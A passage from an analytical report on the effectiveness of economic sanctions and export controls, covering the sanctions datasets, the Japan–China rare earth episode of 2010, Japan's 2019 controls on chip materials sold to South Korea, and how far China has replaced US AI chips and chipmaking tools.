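| Labour standards | 33 | 58% | 0% |
| Environmental rules | 76 | 92% | 53% |
| All | 195 | 67% | 42% |

The gap is smaller in the broader TIES data. If negotiated settlements count as successes and unresolved cases as failures, 262 of the 567 cases that stopped at a threat succeeded (46 percent), compared with 314 of the 845 in which sanctions followed (37 percent). Threats probably work better than sanctions, but the disputes over fishing and import rules that Drezner studied may exaggerate the difference for more serious conflicts.

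Statistical corrections for this selection bias are hard to get right. Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, jointly modeled whether sanctions are imposed and whether they succeed, and found that the two processes are linked. Drezner objected that the model omits the threat stage and that a few long-running embargoes, such as the American one on Cuba, could drive its results. He also conceded that the bias could run the other way, since governments may not make threats they expect to fail. For chip controls, researchers have no list of the measures that the US government considered but dropped for fear of losing magnet supplies.

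The cost to the target also seems to matter when sanctions are only threatened. *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats*, which uses the TIES data, finds that threats become much more effective as the expected cost to the target rises. This supports Kranz's prediction that the side with more to lose gives way, although the test includes only the target's losses.

### Controls that make no demand

Compute controls fit these datasets poorly because they mainly aim to slow China's progress, while TIES includes only measures meant to change the target's behavior. In an interview for EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024), Drezner gives the CoCom technology embargo as an example of sanctions imposed without any real demand.

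The closest equivalent to the chip controls in Hufbauer's data is a group of 32 episodes in which the sender wanted to weaken the target's military. The sender succeeded in 10 of them, or 31 percent, about the same rate as for sanctions in general. But these episodes, which span a century and range from blockades to arms embargoes, are too few and too varied to conclude that the chip controls have a 31 percent chance of success.

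The datasets are more useful for studying how long measures last. Half the TIES cases ended within a year and 95 percent within nine years. The average was 2.4 years, compared with 6.4 in an earlier version of Hufbauer's data, which has few threats and concentrates on prominent disputes. In *Economic Sanctions*, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) use the Global Sanctions Data Base, which has 1,547 cases up to 2023. They report that, among sanctions that have ended, those from the 1950s lasted more than 13 years on average and those from the 2010s lasted 2.7. This comparison exaggerates the change, because a sanction from the 2010s that will last thirty years hasn't ended yet and so isn't in the average.

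Felbermayr and colleagues also cite evidence that senders are more likely to give up on trade sanctions than on some other kinds. They suggest that financial and travel sanctions last because they cost the sender little. Chip controls cost American companies a lot of sales, so on this evidence they should be less durable than a travel ban on Chinese officials, unless the companies can sell the same chips elsewhere, as Nvidia largely can.

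### How much trade a cutoff stops

Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From Imposition to Lifting* that sanctions reduce trade between sender and target by 58 percent on average. This is 50 percent larger than the estimate from older methods, which handled the lifting of sanctions badly.

The sanctions on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine had a smaller effect. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) compares Russia's trade with many countries up to 2023, allowing for the size of each economy and its other trading partners. Trade with the countries that imposed sanctions fell by about 24 percent relative to trade with those that did not. American and Canadian sanctions had the largest effects, and British and Japanese ones the smallest. Sweden's trade with Russia fell far more than Malta's, although both apply the same EU rules.

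Russia's trade with China, India and Turkey rose by more than ordinary trade diversion can explain. Yalcin and colleagues conclude that the direct costs of trading with these countries fell, perhaps by enough to offset Russia's losses. Total trade is a crude measure, though, because a country can replace German cars with Chinese ones and still be unable to buy a particular machine tool.

Felbermayr, Kirilakha and colleagues found in *The global sanctions data base* that the success rate of sanctions rose until 1995 and then fell. Wider access to other suppliers may also explain the decline. China can use that access to obtain chips through Malaysia, but the United States has found fewer third countries that can supply dysprosium.

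### Japan and Chinese rare earths after 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near the disputed Senkaku Islands, which China calls the Diaoyu, and Japan arrested the captain. About two weeks later, Japanese traders reported that Chinese customs officers were holding up their rare earth shipments, and the New York Times reported that China had stopped shipments to Japan. Japan released the captain on 24 September, but trade did not return to normal until around late November.

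China denied that it had ordered an embargo, and no one has published such an order. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examined Japanese import records port by port and did not find the uniform drop that a national ban should have caused. Beijing had also cut its worldwide export quotas sharply in July, two months before the collision, so some shipments might have stalled anyway. Still, the traders' accounts are too consistent to dismiss, and the most likely explanation is an informal slowdown that some ports enforced and others didn't. The Global Sanctions Data Base leaves out unofficial boycotts, so it would not include an episode like this.

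The slowdown is a poor explanation for the captain's release. Japan released him within days of the first reports, before any factory could have run short. Beijing was also applying other pressure, including the detention of four Japanese employees of a construction company.

Its effect on Japanese policy was much larger. The government set aside about 100 billion yen for recycling, substitutes and foreign mines. In 2011 a state agency and the trading company Sojitz agreed to provide $250 million to Lynas, an Australian company that became the largest rare earth producer outside China. China's share of Japanese rare earth imports fell from about 90 percent before the dispute to about 60 percent by the early 2020s.

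Even with public money and a clear warning, Japan took more than a decade to replace a third of its rare earth supply from China. Nearly all the replacement was in light rare earths such as neodymium. Japan still relied almost entirely on China for dysprosium and terbium, and in May 2025 Suzuki had to stop making the Swift.

### South Korea and Japanese chip materials after 2019

In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for three materials that South Korean companies use to make chips and displays. Korean courts had recently ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour before 1945. The Japanese government cited security concerns and denied that it was retaliating for the rulings.

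The table uses Korean trade data to compare Japan's share of South Korean imports of each material in the last full year before the controls with its share in 2022.

| Material | Use | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Etching and cleaning wafers | 42% | 8% |
| Photoresist | Transferring patterns onto wafers | 93% | 77% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | Flexible displays | 45% | 33% |

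Korean companies replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride fastest. Their imports of it from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020, as domestic firms such as Soulbrain expanded and chipmakers approved their products. Photoresist was much harder to replace. Some of the new supply came from a plant in Belgium that a Japanese company partly owned, so its technology was still Japanese.

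No major Korean chip plant stopped production. Japan approved its first licences within weeks, so Korean companies never had to manage without Japanese photoresist. The case shows how fast a rich country with strong chemical companies can replace a material it already partly understands. China would need to do more than this to replace ASML's machines.

Japan won no quick concession. The controls lasted three years and eight months, by which time Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride had lost most of their Korean sales. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023 because the two governments had settled the underlying political dispute, after a new South Korean president proposed that a Korean foundation compensate the victims.

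### What restrictions do to innovation

Laura Alfaro, Harald Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, studied how inventors and exporters responded to China's restrictions on rare earth exports around 2010. They used a language model to identify patents related to rare earths and measured how heavily each industry depends on the metals. After the restrictions, innovation and exports rose in industries outside China that use many rare earths.

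Alfaro and colleagues estimate that rare earths are complements to other inputs, so a manufacturer can't easily make up for a missing magnet by buying more steel or copper. Scarcity therefore makes it very profitable to get more out of each gram. For example, Honda and Daido Steel announced in 2016 a magnet for hybrid cars that contained no dysprosium or terbium.

This is good evidence for the prediction that using a chokepoint speeds up the search for alternatives. But the innovation reduced how much manufacturers bought more than it reduced China's ability to hurt them. A factory that needs half as much dysprosium per motor still stops if it gets none, and the 2025 shutdowns came after 15 years of such innovation.

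### What US controls did to companies

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani, Lina Han and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York identified the American suppliers of Chinese companies that BIS had restricted under export controls, and compared those suppliers with similar firms. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent more than expected around the announcements, a combined loss of roughly $130 billion in market value. Their revenue, profits and bank borrowing later fell too.

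The American suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted, probably because they feared BIS would restrict those customers next. Controls can therefore reduce trade by more than their text requires. Crosignani and colleagues found little sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

Nvidia's research spending rose from $7.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, as demand for AI chips grew everywhere outside China. So far, this doesn't support chip companies' frequent argument that losing Chinese revenue will force them to cut research. The argument is stronger for makers of chipmaking equipment, which have fewer other buyers and sold more than 40 percent of the world's new machines to China in 2024.

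### How far China has replaced American chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years, and by October he put it at zero. These figures alone don't show that Chinese substitution is almost complete, because Chinese firms' market share can rise without any increase in their output. If Chinese firms make 500,000 AI chips a year and the country imports a million, their share is 33 percent. If imports then fall to 100,000 and domestic output stays the same, their share rises to 83 percent, even though Chinese buyers have 60 percent fewer chips.

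Estimates of actual output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026. CSIS estimates that TSMC made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei before discovering where they were going. Some of Huawei's earlier output depended on this silicon, so the early figures overstate what Chinese factories could produce themselves.

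The domestic share of chip purchases also overstates the domestic share of computing power when domestic chips are less powerful than imported ones. If half the chips that Chinese companies buy are domestic and each does 40 percent of the work of an imported one, domestic chips supply only 29 percent of the computing power. In the Council on Foreign Relations' projection for Huawei, China makes more chips every year but still falls behind Nvidia.

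Chinese companies such as Naura and AMEC sell competitive machines for etching and cleaning wafers, but China is far behind in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. It also reported that month that a government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV lithography machine, which produced the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The project aimed to make one by 2028, though people close to it thought 2030 was more realistic.

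### Checking old forecasts

Analysts currently estimate that China will need 5 to 10 years to match Western design software or EUV machines, and that other countries will need at least 5 years to process their own rare earths. The accuracy of earlier forecasts gives some indication of how reliable these estimates are.

| Forecast or plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| US Government Accountability Office, April 2010: rebuilding an American rare earth supply chain may take up to 15 years | Fifteen years later, American mining had resumed but a Ford plant closed for lack of Chinese magnets |
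| Molycorp, owner of the Mountain Pass mine, around 2011: about 19,000 tonnes a year by the end of 2012 | Prices collapsed and the company went bankrupt in 2015 |
| China's "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015: a goal usually read as 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips by 2025 | The research firm IC Insights put the share at 17 percent in 2021 and expected 21 percent in 2026 |
| US controls of October 2022: limits meant to hold Chinese logic chips at about 14 nanometres | Huawei sold a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor in August 2023 |
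| ASML's chief executive, spring 2025: China would need "many, many years" to build an EUV machine | A prototype reportedly already existed, though it had made no chips |

These examples were selected, so they don't show the average error. They suggest that governments and companies were too optimistic about large-scale, affordable production, while outsiders underestimated how soon a determined buyer could make something that works at all. SMIC made the 7-nanometre processor with older lithography machines it already owned, at a higher cost and probably with more defective chips.

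A forecast of "5 to 10 years" can therefore be right about commercial production but wrong about a first prototype. The prototype date may matter more for military uses, because an army can pay ten times the market price for a few thousand chips. Training leading AI models takes hundreds of thousands of chips, so the commercial production date is the better guide for compute. Faster AI progress could bring both dates forward, since AI systems increasingly design machines and materials, but it can't as easily shorten the years a mine needs for permits and construction.

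Cheap Chinese competition explains much of the failure on rare earths, as it does for gallium. China's chip companies have faced less of this problem because American controls keep their strongest competitor out of the market and the Chinese government funds much of their work.

### Counting restrictions in earnings calls

Natalucci and Rebucci use earnings calls to test their prediction that companies would worry about Chinese restrictions as well as American ones. They plot mentions of American technology restrictions and of Chinese rare earth restrictions as shares of the total. American restrictions dominate from 2019 until late 2024. The Chinese share then rises quickly, and by the end of 2025 the gap is less than ten percentage points.

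This is reasonable evidence that Chinese controls became a serious business concern in 2025, but it measures attention to the controls rather than the damage they caused. A carmaker may mention magnets because its plant has closed, or because an investor asked about them, even though it has six months' stock. A company such as MP Materials may mention Chinese controls because they raise its profits.

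The count also covers only companies that hold such calls. Huawei, probably the firm that American controls have hurt most, is not listed on a stock exchange and so adds nothing to the American line. The two lines could therefore meet even if American restrictions did far more harm.

Above all, the calls can't show what deterred either government. Managers would have talked about both sets of controls in late 2025 whether Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule because of magnet shortages, exporters' complaints or both. A sharper test would check whether companies that depend on Chinese magnets lobbied harder for concessions than similar companies that don't.

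### Why averages may mislead here

Hardly any pair of rivals in the sanctions datasets could do each other comparable harm. In the great majority of Hufbauer's cases, the target was much smaller than the sender. Felbermayr and colleagues conclude that sanctions usually cost senders little, partly because of this difference in size. If five of the 1,412 TIES cases involved rivals with equally strong chokepoints, reversing all five outcomes would change the overall success rate by about a third of a percentage point. The averages therefore provide almost no evidence on whether mutual dependency makes controls more or less durable.

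Broad categories cause similar problems in studies of substitution. Akimitsu warns that a measure of concentration is informative only if the market's boundary lies where substitution becomes hard. "Rare earths" is too broad a market for a magnet maker, and so is "AI chips" for a developer who needs to train a large model. Akimitsu also cites Barrot and Sauvagnat, who found that when a natural disaster hit a supplier, its customers suffered most if the product was specific to them and hard to replace.

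A supplier's share of imports can fall sharply while the shortage it could cause by stopping exports hardly changes. Suppose a motor manufacturer needs 100 tonnes of neodymium and 2 tonnes of dysprosium a year, all from China, and every motor uses the two metals in the same proportion. The manufacturer finds other suppliers for 60 tonnes of the neodymium but only 0.2 tonnes of the dysprosium. China's share of its rare earths falls from 100 to 41 percent. If China then stops all exports, the manufacturer can make only 10 percent of its usual output, because it runs out of dysprosium first.

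A Chinese chip plant that has domestic machines for every step except lithography faces the same problem as a chip designer who lacks one piece of software. Equipment statistics may show steady progress for years while the plant still needs ASML's machines and spare parts.
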